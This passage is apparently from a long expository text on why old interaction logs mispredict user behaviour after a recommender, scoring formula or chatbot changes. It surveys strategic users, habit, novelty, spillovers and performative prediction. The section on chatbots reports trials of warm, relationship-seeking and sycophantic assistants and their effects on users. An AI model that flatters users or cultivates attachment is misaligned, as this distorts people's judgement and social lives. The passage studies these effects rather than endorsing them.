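Cen and colleagues model the first kind of behaviour, in which users try to shape future output, as a repeated game. The service begins with a finite set of user models and a probability for each. At each step, the service uses its policy to turn these probabilities into a recommendation, the user responds, both receive a payoff, and the service updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The user chooses a way of responding once, at the start, with full knowledge of the service's policy and its set of user models.

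A naive user always gives the response with the best immediate payoff. A strategic user works out what the service will eventually infer from each way of responding, then picks the one with the best long-run payoff after subtracting a penalty for departing from naive behaviour. Because strategic users look only at long-run payoffs, the service can't prevent strategic behaviour by waiting a month before it learns from clicks.

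Now suppose the service has run policy $p$ until its probabilities settle, and uses the resulting user model to predict its own payoff under another policy. Cen and colleagues prove that, however small a change we allow, there is a policy $p'$ within that distance of $p$, and a user with certain tastes, for which

$$|\text{predicted payoff} - \text{actual payoff}| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\zeta^2 - 4(\beta-\alpha)} \;-\; \varepsilon$$

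Here $\zeta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs that the service could predict under $p'$ across all possible user models. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower and upper limits on the variance of the service's payoff, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. If that variance is nearly the same however the user behaves, the error is about as large as possible.

Neither a lack of overlap nor overly simple user models can explain this failure. Cen and colleagues assume that the old policy recommends everything at least occasionally, so overlap holds, and that the service's user models are detailed enough to match almost any behaviour. With naive users, the same models predict a new policy's payoff as accurately as the service wants, provided that the policy makes similar recommendations to similar users.

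But the theorem only shows that such a policy and such a user exist, not how often a real policy change produces an error this large or how many real users have tastes like these.

### Hiding a taste for comedies

Cen and colleagues illustrate their model with a user who likes both horror films and comedies but clicks only on horror. Suppose a similar user would enjoy 60% of a service's horror films, 57% of its comedies and none of its westerns or musicals. The service has equal numbers of films in these four genres. It shows people who play only one genre 97 films from that genre in every 100, plus one from each of the others. It shows people who play several genres an even mix of all four.

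If this user plays every film they would enjoy, the service shows them the even mix, and they enjoy about 29 films per 100 recommendations (25 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.57). If they play only horror, they enjoy 58. A strategic user therefore skips every comedy, and the log shows a 60% response to horror and a 0% response to comedy.

The service considers two new policies. The first removes the goriest tenth of the horror films. This user enjoyed all of those, and would enjoy 50 of every 90 horror films that remain. A horror feed would then supply 54 enjoyable films per 100 and a comedy feed 55, so the user would switch to playing only comedies. The second policy shows everyone the even mix regardless of what they play, so the user would have no reason to hide a taste for comedy.

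| Plays per 100 recommendations | Horror, predicted | Horror, actual | Comedy, predicted | Comedy, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriest tenth of horror dropped | 53.9 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
| Same mix for everyone | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 14.3 |

If the service drops the gory films, its prediction is almost right for total plays but about as wrong as it could be for how much violence people will watch.

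The user needs to know more to produce one error than the other. To switch to comedy after the gory films are removed, the user must know that a comedy feed they have never seen would be better by 1.4 films in 100. A user who doesn't know this keeps playing horror, as the service predicted. Under the other policy, the user only needs to learn that their plays no longer affect what they see, which the service might announce.

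The old log will correctly predict responses to a new policy if users have the same mistaken belief about both policies, because they will respond to both in the same way. The accuracy of these predictions therefore depends on whether people's beliefs change when the policy does. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge of the algorithm is a strong assumption, but their claim that imperfect knowledge will only make the effects worse does not hold in this case.

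The service could collect extra signals, such as how long people linger on a film's page, but users who find out may start to change that behaviour too. Cen and colleagues instead recommend giving people less reason to strategise, for example by letting them choose between several feeds. In this case, a feed of half horror and half comedy would supply 58.5 enjoyable films per 100, slightly more than the user gets by hiding their taste for comedies. The user could then play whatever they liked, and the log would record that taste.

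### The same songs with different instructions

To find out whether people behave this way, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*). They analysed data from 657 people, excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random from a fixed collection, whatever the listener did.

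The researchers varied only what they told participants. For the incentive condition, they told half that the system would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. For the information condition, before the second session, they told one group that likes and dislikes would now count for more, told another that listening time would, and gave a third no information about what counted.

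People in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The group without information averaged about nine. If exogeneity held, the three averages should have differed only by chance, because the songs came from the same pool. A user model fitted to the listening-time group would have predicted 6.4 for the likes group and missed almost half of its likes and dislikes.

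People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and used the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They listened to each song for less time, as if they were sorting through music to teach the system rather than to enjoy it.

The participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

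- Each person saw only one version of the incentive condition, so they could not easily guess what the researchers were comparing.
- Some behaviour changed that the instructions never mentioned. For instance, the listening-time group gave fewer likes and dislikes than the group without information.
- Age made a difference. The prospect of recommendations led people under 35 to skip many more songs early, while older people responded mainly with likes, dislikes and clicks.

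The second argument is weaker than it looks, because participants who read that listening time counts for more can infer that likes count for less, and then act as they think the researchers want. The incentive condition is better evidence. But if people were strategising, information about what counts should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They call this surprising and suggest that people relied on habits from services such as Spotify. If they are right, some logged behaviour reflects what users learned about other systems, and it may persist when this system's policy changes.

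Because the rule never changed, one laboratory session is enough to establish that people's responses depend on what they believe about it. We can't learn from the session what people believe about real services, which seldom explain their rules so clearly. We also can't tell from the averages how many people strategised, or from ten minutes of listening whether the effect lasts.

### What it costs to fool a formula

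Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. Lenders could keep the formula secret and refit it as borrowers adapt. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tried to predict such adaptation instead.

In their model, each person has a natural level of some behaviour, such as sending $x_0$ texts a week. A formula pays $\beta$ for each text, and moving away from the natural level costs the person $\frac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2$. The best choice is then

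$$x = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

How people respond to a text's weight in the formula therefore changes with the formula, but the cost $c$ does not. Like the users' thresholds in the plan example, $c$ is a structural parameter. An analyst who knows $c$ for each behaviour can calculate how people would respond to an untried formula, then choose the formula that will be most accurate after they respond.

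To measure the costs, the researchers built an app that recorded phone use and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. In some weeks, the app offered a random payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 cents) for each text sent. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that some payments were negative, so people lost money for each text or call. Texts were the easiest behaviour to manipulate. Calls were harder, and receiving a call was more than twice as costly to manipulate as making one.

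Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain trait. For example, they offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as having a high income. The standard formula, fitted to data from weeks without incentives, paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated costs of changing behaviour were 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so the model implies that a typical person who knew the formula would make one extra call a week (0.625 / 0.591) and send 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035). The robust formula, which accounts for these responses, kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents.

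The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the two formulas and either showed it to them or kept it hidden. The table gives the typical error of each formula when people could see it and the error the model had predicted. The second row combines income with intelligence and overall phone activity.

| Formula shown | Standard, predicted | Standard, measured | Robust, predicted | Robust, measured |
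|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $4.66 | $3.87 | $3.83 | $3.66 |
| All three traits | $4.34 | $4.93 | $3.85 | $4.31 |

The robust formula reduced the error by 13% across the three traits and by 5% for income. These estimates are imprecise because the income comparison is based on fewer than 100 person-weeks for each formula.

This is one of the few cases in which researchers estimated a structural parameter under one set of rules and used it to predict behaviour under rules that people had not yet faced. The model correctly predicted that the robust formula would do better, but was less accurate about the size of the gain. The measured gain was about a quarter of the predicted gain for income ($0.21 against $0.83) and somewhat larger than predicted for all three traits ($0.62 against $0.49).

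This kind of experiment is expensive, so the researchers also tried asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. The answers greatly overstated how hard it is to manipulate texts. Even so, an income formula based on them had a predicted error of $3.64, close to the $3.59 for a formula based on the experiment's measurements and well below the $3.88 for the standard one. For intelligence, all three formulas did about equally well. The researchers calculated these errors from their model and did not check them against people's actual behaviour.

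The method suits decisions where everyone wants the same outcome and the formula is short. In Kenya, everyone wanted a higher payment, and no formula had more than three terms. Social network users want different things from their feeds and can respond to each post in many ways. Cen and colleagues doubt that a platform could model each user's goals well enough to predict behaviour in such complex settings.

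### Better prompts for a better model

People also adapt when nobody is judging them and they only want a good result. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image model. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without saying which, and required at least ten attempts. The best fifth of participants earned a bonus of $8.

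The researchers scored each image by its similarity to the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and this difference grew from one attempt to the next.

To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the researchers ran everyone's prompts again on both models.

| Prompts written for | Model that ran them | Gain over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts |
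|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |

A developer who tested DALL-E 3 on old prompts would have found a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The rest came from people writing prompts that suited the new model. The exact split is uncertain, since the reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for the part due to prompts. These longer prompts hardly helped DALL-E 2, so its users had little reason to write them, and its log would have contained few examples.

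The result clearly shows that a test that replays old messages fails here, but exogeneity may still hold. The participants did not know which model they had and could learn about it only from the images. They may all have followed one rule, such as adding detail whenever the last image captured the detail they had asked for. In that case they would respond to a given history the same way under both models, and the developer's problem would be a lack of overlap, because DALL-E 2 rarely produces the histories that lead to long prompts. Exogeneity fails once people know about the model from earlier sessions or from friends, because they will then write a different first prompt before the log contains anything to explain it.

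A developer can't easily replace this learning with software. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, often because it added irrelevant details or changed the meaning.

Jahani and colleagues studied one upgrade and one session, and they call for similar work on text and programming. For chatbots, Williams and colleagues compared requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but this is only indirect evidence because they counted undesired replies. Users could have learned to get much more out of the new model without changing that count. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users discount a chatbot's usual level of flattery, which would mean that people also adapt how they interpret replies.

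### Users who neither know nor care

A developer might reply that most people don't know how a recommender works and wouldn't change their behaviour if they did. If so, logs from the old policy are a good guide to behaviour under a new one, as the result for naive users implies.

There is some evidence that users respond to the algorithm itself. After the music experiment, Cen and colleagues asked people whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% described doing so, including someone who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Another 28% gave answers that showed no strategising, and 25% were unclear. These shares are rough. The question gave examples of strategising, and the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, across which the share it counted as strategic had a standard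 deviation of 19 percentage points.

People who rarely used music services also responded less in the experiment itself. The prospect of recommendations raised their likes and dislikes by 1.5, which could be due to chance, compared with 4.7 for frequent users.

In Kenya, people had money at stake but often didn't know how to earn it. When the app offered to pay those who looked like high earners but hid the formula, participants on average made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. These changes were small enough to be due to chance. The standard income formula was no less accurate in those weeks than in weeks without incentives, although the error across all three traits rose from $3.70 to $4.00.

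So the reply is partly right, and the size of the error depends on how many users it doesn't describe. Suppose a quarter of the film service's users hide a taste for comedies, while the rest have the same tastes but play whatever they enjoy. If the service starts recommending the same mix to everyone, it will predict 10.7 comedy plays per 100 recommendations, a quarter below the true figure of 14.3. If heavy users are more likely to strategise, as the music experiment suggests, the error will be larger, because they account for more of the plays.

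People can also hold beliefs about a system without knowing how it works. In the music experiment, a sentence or two of instructions changed people's behaviour even though the player still chose songs at random. A news story or a release announcement could have the same effect on users who had never thought about the algorithm.

The reply is weakest when people are learning to use a better tool. The participants in the image study didn't know which model they had, and none was an expert at writing prompts. They still adapted within ten attempts, and weaker and stronger performers did not clearly differ in how much they gained from adapting.

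## Effects that build up over time and across users

The people in the image study adapted within one session. Other changes take weeks or months, after which users may respond differently to the same reply. To predict the effects of a permanent release, a developer must therefore predict how users will change as well as how they respond now.

### Stable dynamics

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, describe a state as a summary of past observations that is sufficient for predicting what a system will do next. A user's state includes their habits, their beliefs about the assistant and their preferences. Suppose a user in state $s_t$ sees $a_t$, gives the response $y_t$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, y_t)$. Stable dynamics is the assumption that

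$$T_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, y_t) = T_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, y_t)$$

for every state, action and response that can arise under the new policy.

Even if this is true, the log only records how people responded in the states the old policy put them in, and the new policy may move people to states nobody has been in before. In the earlier example of cooking videos, suppose the old feed never showed anyone more than three a day and the new one shows twenty. A model fitted to the old log will predict steadily growing interest, even if viewers get sick of the videos after eight.

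We could say that the dynamics have changed, because a cooking video used to raise interest and now lowers it. Or we could add the number of videos watched that day to the state, and say that the process is the same under both feeds but nobody in the log watched more than three. The prediction fails either way, but the second description is more useful because the developer can use it to decide which data to collect.

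Users' states can change in several ways:

- *Novelty*: people try something because it is new or unfamiliar, then stop. Visitors to a news site click on a changed button until they learn what it does.
- *Habit*: using something today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. People who cut down on social media for three weeks because researchers paid them to still used it less after the payments ended.
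- *Learned trust*: people revise their beliefs about what a system's output is worth. Those who keep seeing poor advertisements stop clicking on good ones too.
- *Changed preferences*: people come to want different things. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were more interested in having an AI companion.

An analyst who sees clicks fall over a month can't tell from the fall alone whether a novelty effect is wearing off or users have lost trust. The difference matters for predicting later clicks, because a novelty effect ends by itself, whereas lost trust may last until the output improves.

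### Learning to ignore advertisements

Microsoft once tested a version of its msn.com home page in which a button that used to open Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *Novelty and Primacy* that the difference in clicks on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. They believe people kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com, and gradually learned that it no longer did. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying its users.

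It is usually hard to tell whether an effect changes over time because users have changed, since the season or another update to the site could also make it grow or shrink. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google isolates the part that comes from changes in users. Google compares two groups that see the new version on the same day. One group has had it for weeks, while Google picks the other afresh each day from a large pool of people who almost always see the old version. Since both groups see the same thing that day, any difference in their clicks must come from what they saw before.

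Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) used this design to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements on Google's search page. After each change, people's willingness to click on advertisements moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. One learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. The researchers attribute the shift to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on.

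In an invented example, a site shows 10% more advertisements, and clicks per advertisement eventually fall by 12%, with half of the fall in the first 30 days. After two weeks, clicks per advertisement are down by 3.3%, so total clicks are up by 6.4% (1.10 × 0.967). In the long run, total clicks are down by 3.2% (1.10 × 0.88). A company relying on a two-week trial would therefore adopt a change that eventually loses money. Google found strong effects of this kind on phones and cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years.

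The Google team also built a model that predicts the long-run drift from quality measures available early on. It worked for a fairly large class of changes to which advertisements appear, but changes to page design were much harder to model. The team had few data points because each one was a study lasting about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that checks on held-out data can seriously overstate accuracy when several of the studies tested similar changes.

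Advertising can also affect outcomes other than willingness to click. In a field experiment on Facebook by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), hiding 82% of advertisements increased time spent on the platform by just 6%.

### A structural model of digital habit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) fitted a structural model of habit to an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of six kinds of phone app, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

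In the model, past use $x$ builds up a stock of habit $s$:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

Each period lasts three weeks, and each unit of the stock raises use by $\lambda$. The three measured effects imply that $\rho$ is about 0.30 and $\lambda$ about 1.15. Cutting use by one minute per day in one period therefore lowers use in the next by about 0.34 minutes per day (0.30 × 1.15).

Allcott and colleagues then predicted the effect of permanently removing people's self-control problems, a change they could not test directly. They started from a second treatment, an app that let participants set their own daily limits, which reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. In the model, lower use weakens the habit, which lowers use further, until the reduction reaches 48 minutes a day, or 31% of total use of these apps.

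The experiment partly tests this prediction. Under these estimates, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes to about 33, 38 and 41 minutes in the following three-week periods. Instead, it shrank slightly and averaged 22 minutes over the twelve weeks. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. The second explanation would violate the assumption of stable dynamics, since the process estimated under one treatment would not describe the other. Until we know which explanation is right, the 31% is a conditional prediction, and the measured 22 minutes is more reliable.

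The study also bears on Lucas's premise that people act on what they expect. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who fully accounted for habit would start cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier, and the model predicts that this would reduce use by 16 minutes a day. The measured reduction was about 2 minutes a day, and the true effect could be zero. But participants correctly predicted how long the effect of the payments would last. They understood the habit but mostly ignored it when deciding how to spend their time, so a model based on past use alone describes them quite well.

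### Weeks with a warmer chatbot

Developers change a chatbot's personality more often than its price. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They created the versions by shifting the model's internal activity by different amounts along a direction associated with seeking a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

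After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who relied on first-conversation ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

By contrast, at the end of the month, people with warm versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate study of single conversations, warmth had no detectable effect a month later. People with warm versions also grew sadder each week about their conversations ending. But most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

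Ratings and attachment peaked at about half of the maximum warmth setting, and Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at just over a quarter of the maximum. A user model fitted to logs from such chatbots could easily learn that users prefer more warmth, and wrongly predict that they would like the warmest chatbot most.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement instead of warmth. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times in three weeks. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and the difference widened from session to session. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so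 the difference widened because the users changed, not because the chatbot learned about them.

By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version, but spent just as much time with others. These effects are small, and they were more likely to appear because Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise.

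*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, and found no significant effects of either. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. A model fitted to ordinary logs would pick up this pattern, which may only mean that people who are already struggling talk to chatbots more.

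Three trials compared using a chatbot with not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had people talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant effect on social health. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 students, in which a supportive chatbot was no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik) found harm when French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that this trial had 12,365 participants and that the treated group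 became lonelier even though they found the conversations pleasant.

| Trial | People | Duration | Comparison | Effect on wellbeing or social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | None detected |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Slightly less satisfied with social interactions |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Different voices and conversation types | None detected |
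| UBC Psychology | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot or journal | No difference in loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Personal AI conversations or life as usual | Lonelier, less satisfied with life |

These results conflict less than they seem to. For a developer replacing one personality with another, the relevant comparison is between chatbots, and those comparisons show small or undetectable effects on wellbeing after a few weeks. If the new personality also draws more people into personal conversations, the French result becomes relevant, because it concerns the effect of having such conversations at all. None of the treatments lasted longer than four weeks, so predicting the effects of a year of use requires other evidence.

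### Predicting the long run from the short run

Few developers will wait a year to see what a release does to people. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues propose a way to predict a long-run outcome from several short-run ones. The analyst starts with old data that contain both, and estimates the average long-run outcome $Y$ among people with short-run results $s$:

$$h(s) = E_{\text{old}}[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

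The analyst then runs a short trial of the new policy, calculates $h$ for everyone in it, and compares the two groups' averages. For example, a music service could use plays and skips from the first two weeks to predict how many people will still subscribe after a year.

This works if the link between short-run and long-run outcomes is the same under the new policy:

$$E_{\text{new}}[\,Y \mid S = s\,] = E_{\text{old}}[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

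Predicting long-run outcomes from short-run measures assumes that two people who look alike on those measures after two weeks will fare the same later, on average, whichever policy they are under. The assumption fails if the policy affects long-run outcomes in ways the short-run measures miss. It also fails if the relationship between the measures and the outcomes has changed since the old data were collected, even if the policy didn't cause the change.

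The trial of warm chatbots shows how predictions from old data can fail. Over the month, ratings of the cold versions rose by about 3.6 points and ratings of the warm ones fell by about 3.2. If an analyst had old data only from cold chatbots, and predicted final ratings by adding 3.6 points to each user's first rating, the predicted advantage of warmth would stay at 11 points. The actual advantage fell to 4.

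Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023), using past experiments that compared 1,098 versions of the service. For each version, they used 14 days of data to predict the effect on day 63. The prediction and the measured effect led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

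That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because if 90% of the changes had no detectable effect, a method that always answered "no effect" would be right 90% of the time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that the index identified between 65% and 79% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results. This is good enough to speed up routine decisions about a streaming service, but nine weeks may be too short to see the effects of a new assistant that gradually changes how much people trust its advice.

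### When other people have the new system too

A trial that lasts long enough can still mislead if it has too few people to reveal spillovers between users. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and an AI assistant improves cover letters enough to make an application 1.5 times as likely to succeed as a rival's.

| Share of applicants with the assistant | Success with it | Success without it | Difference |
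|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% | 9.9% | 5 points |
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| 100% | 10% | – | – |

A trial with 20 applicants would suggest that the assistant raises everyone's chances by half. After full release, everyone's chance remains 10% because there are still only 100 jobs. Enlarging the trial to half of all applicants hardly helps, because those without the assistant now do worse than they would if nobody had it. Their results therefore no longer show what applicants' chances were before the assistant was introduced.

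Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole groups to the new system, so that people who affect one another get the same treatment. The Mexican school subsidy experiment did this with villages, which is why Attanasio and colleagues could detect the rise in child wages. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured the problem at Airbnb by testing the same fee change first on individual listings and then on clusters of similar ones. They estimated that interference between listings accounted for about a third of the effect measured with individual listings.

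Grouping users doesn't help measure reactions from outside the group. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment on users can't capture how advertisers respond to a change, because advertisers deal with the whole market at once.

Small trials can also underestimate an effect. Allcott and colleagues leave interactions between users out of their model, and point out that if one person's social media use increases other people's, self-control problems have a larger effect on the whole population than they calculate. The French trial may have the same limitation. According to Osmonbekov, people who talked to chatbots ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Those friends and relatives lost some company too, but few of them would have been in the trial. If everybody talked to chatbots, people might lose company both because they withdrew and because their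 friends did.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Some systems influence people by publishing a prediction. If a navigation app forecasts a long delay on a side street, some drivers avoid the street, and the delay is shorter than it would have been without the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. It writes $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears when a company uses a model with parameters $\theta$, because changing the model can change the data.

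Companies often deal with this by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, release it, collect new data and fit it again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this settles down. Their condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the distributions they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the error that training minimises curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of that error changes as the model or the data change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1.

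In the side-street example, the model is a single number, the forecast $\theta$ in minutes, which the company resets each week to the previous week's average actual time. With half the squared error as the measure, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so retraining settles if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Suppose the actual time is $30 - 0.5\,\theta$ if drivers react mildly and $50 - 1.5\,\theta$ if they react strongly. In both cases, a forecast of 20 minutes comes true, but the company starts with a forecast of 22.

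| Week | Forecast, mild reaction ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | Forecast, strong reaction ($\varepsilon = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 30.1 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 4.8 |

With the mild reaction, the error halves every week. With the strong one, it grows by half every week, even though each forecast in the right-hand column correctly describes the week before. Eventually the street alternates between empty and jammed, and the straight-line formula no longer applies.

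Once retraining settles, the company has a model that predicts accurately as long as it stays in use. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Another forecast might lead to traffic that is better for drivers or easier to predict, so the stable model may not be the best available. Its accuracy also doesn't mean that the company can predict the effect of a different forecast. After a year of forecasting 20 minutes, the log contains the same forecast and the same average time every week. If the company then shows 15 minutes, the street will take 22.5 minutes if drivers react mildly and 27.5 if they react strongly, and the log is consistent with either reaction.

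### When a log reveals the effect of a prediction

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when old records are enough to learn how a prediction affects the outcome. It assumes that the outcome depends on the prediction and on some known features, such as rain and the day of the week. But a model usually calculates its prediction from the same features. If the app forecasts long delays whenever it rains, and only then, nobody can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the rain.

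They identify three situations in which the forecast's effect can be separated from the rain's. In the simplest, the company adds randomness to its predictions, so identical rainy days get different forecasts. In another, the company rounds its predictions. If the app shows forecasts in steps of five minutes, two days with almost the same rain can get forecasts of 20 and 25 minutes. A jump in travel times between those days must then come from the forecast, provided that rain itself has no sudden effects.

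The last condition is that the company's model is more complex than the features' direct effect on the outcome. If rain directly increases travel times linearly but the forecast rises and falls irregularly with rain, any matching irregularities in travel times come from the forecast. The analyst has to know that rain's direct effect is simple. When one of these conditions holds, the analyst can include the old prediction as an input to the user model, then estimate what would happen with a different prediction. In the paper's experiments, models fitted this way carried over to newly released predictors.

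The method assumes that each outcome depends only on its own prediction. But drivers who see the same forecast slow each other down, so anyone analysing the side street would have to compare whole days instead of individual drivers.

A chatbot's replies contain randomness of the first kind, which is more useful for estimating short-run effects than slow ones. If the old assistant in the plan example sometimes approves a bad plan and sometimes objects to a similar one, its log contains evidence about the effect of a single verdict. But these chance differences even out over many plans, so almost no user in the log has had long experience with an assistant that approves 90% of plans. The log therefore contains almost no evidence about how that experience affects people.

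## Predicting preference shifts before a recommender is released

When a log doesn't record users' long-term exposure to a new policy, a developer can try to simulate it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues did this for recommender systems, using a neural network to estimate how a new recommender would change its users' tastes. They called the method a first step and tested it only on simulated users. Because they had written the rules those users followed, they knew the users' true tastes and could measure the error in the estimates, which nobody can do with real people.

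### Reading tastes from choices

A log records what people chose, not what they liked. To get from choices to tastes, the method relies on a choice rule, an assumed formula for how likely a user with given tastes is to pick each item from a slate (the list of items on the screen). In the experiment, the probability that a user with tastes $u$ picks item $x$ from slate $s$ is proportional to

$$s(x)\; e^{\beta\,(u \cdot x)}$$

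Here $s(x)$ is the share of the slate made up of items like $x$, and $u \cdot x$ measures how well the item suits the user. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently users pick what suits them. If $\beta$ is zero, they pick at random.

The network takes in the slates and choices so far and gives a probability for each set of tastes the user might now have. The choice rule converts these into probabilities for the next choice, and training adjusts the network until they fit the logged choices. The network learns how tastes change from the sequence of slates and choices, so the developer doesn't have to specify it. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the developer runs the network forward with that recommender picking the slates.

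The estimated tastes depend heavily on the choice rule. Suppose a user sees an even mix of cooking and sport and picks cooking 80% of the time, or four times as often as sport. Then $\beta$ times the difference in how well the two suit the user must equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The difference is 1.39 if $\beta$ is 1, but 0.35 if $\beta$ is 4. The same choices could therefore come from a strong taste that the user follows erratically or a mild one they follow consistently.

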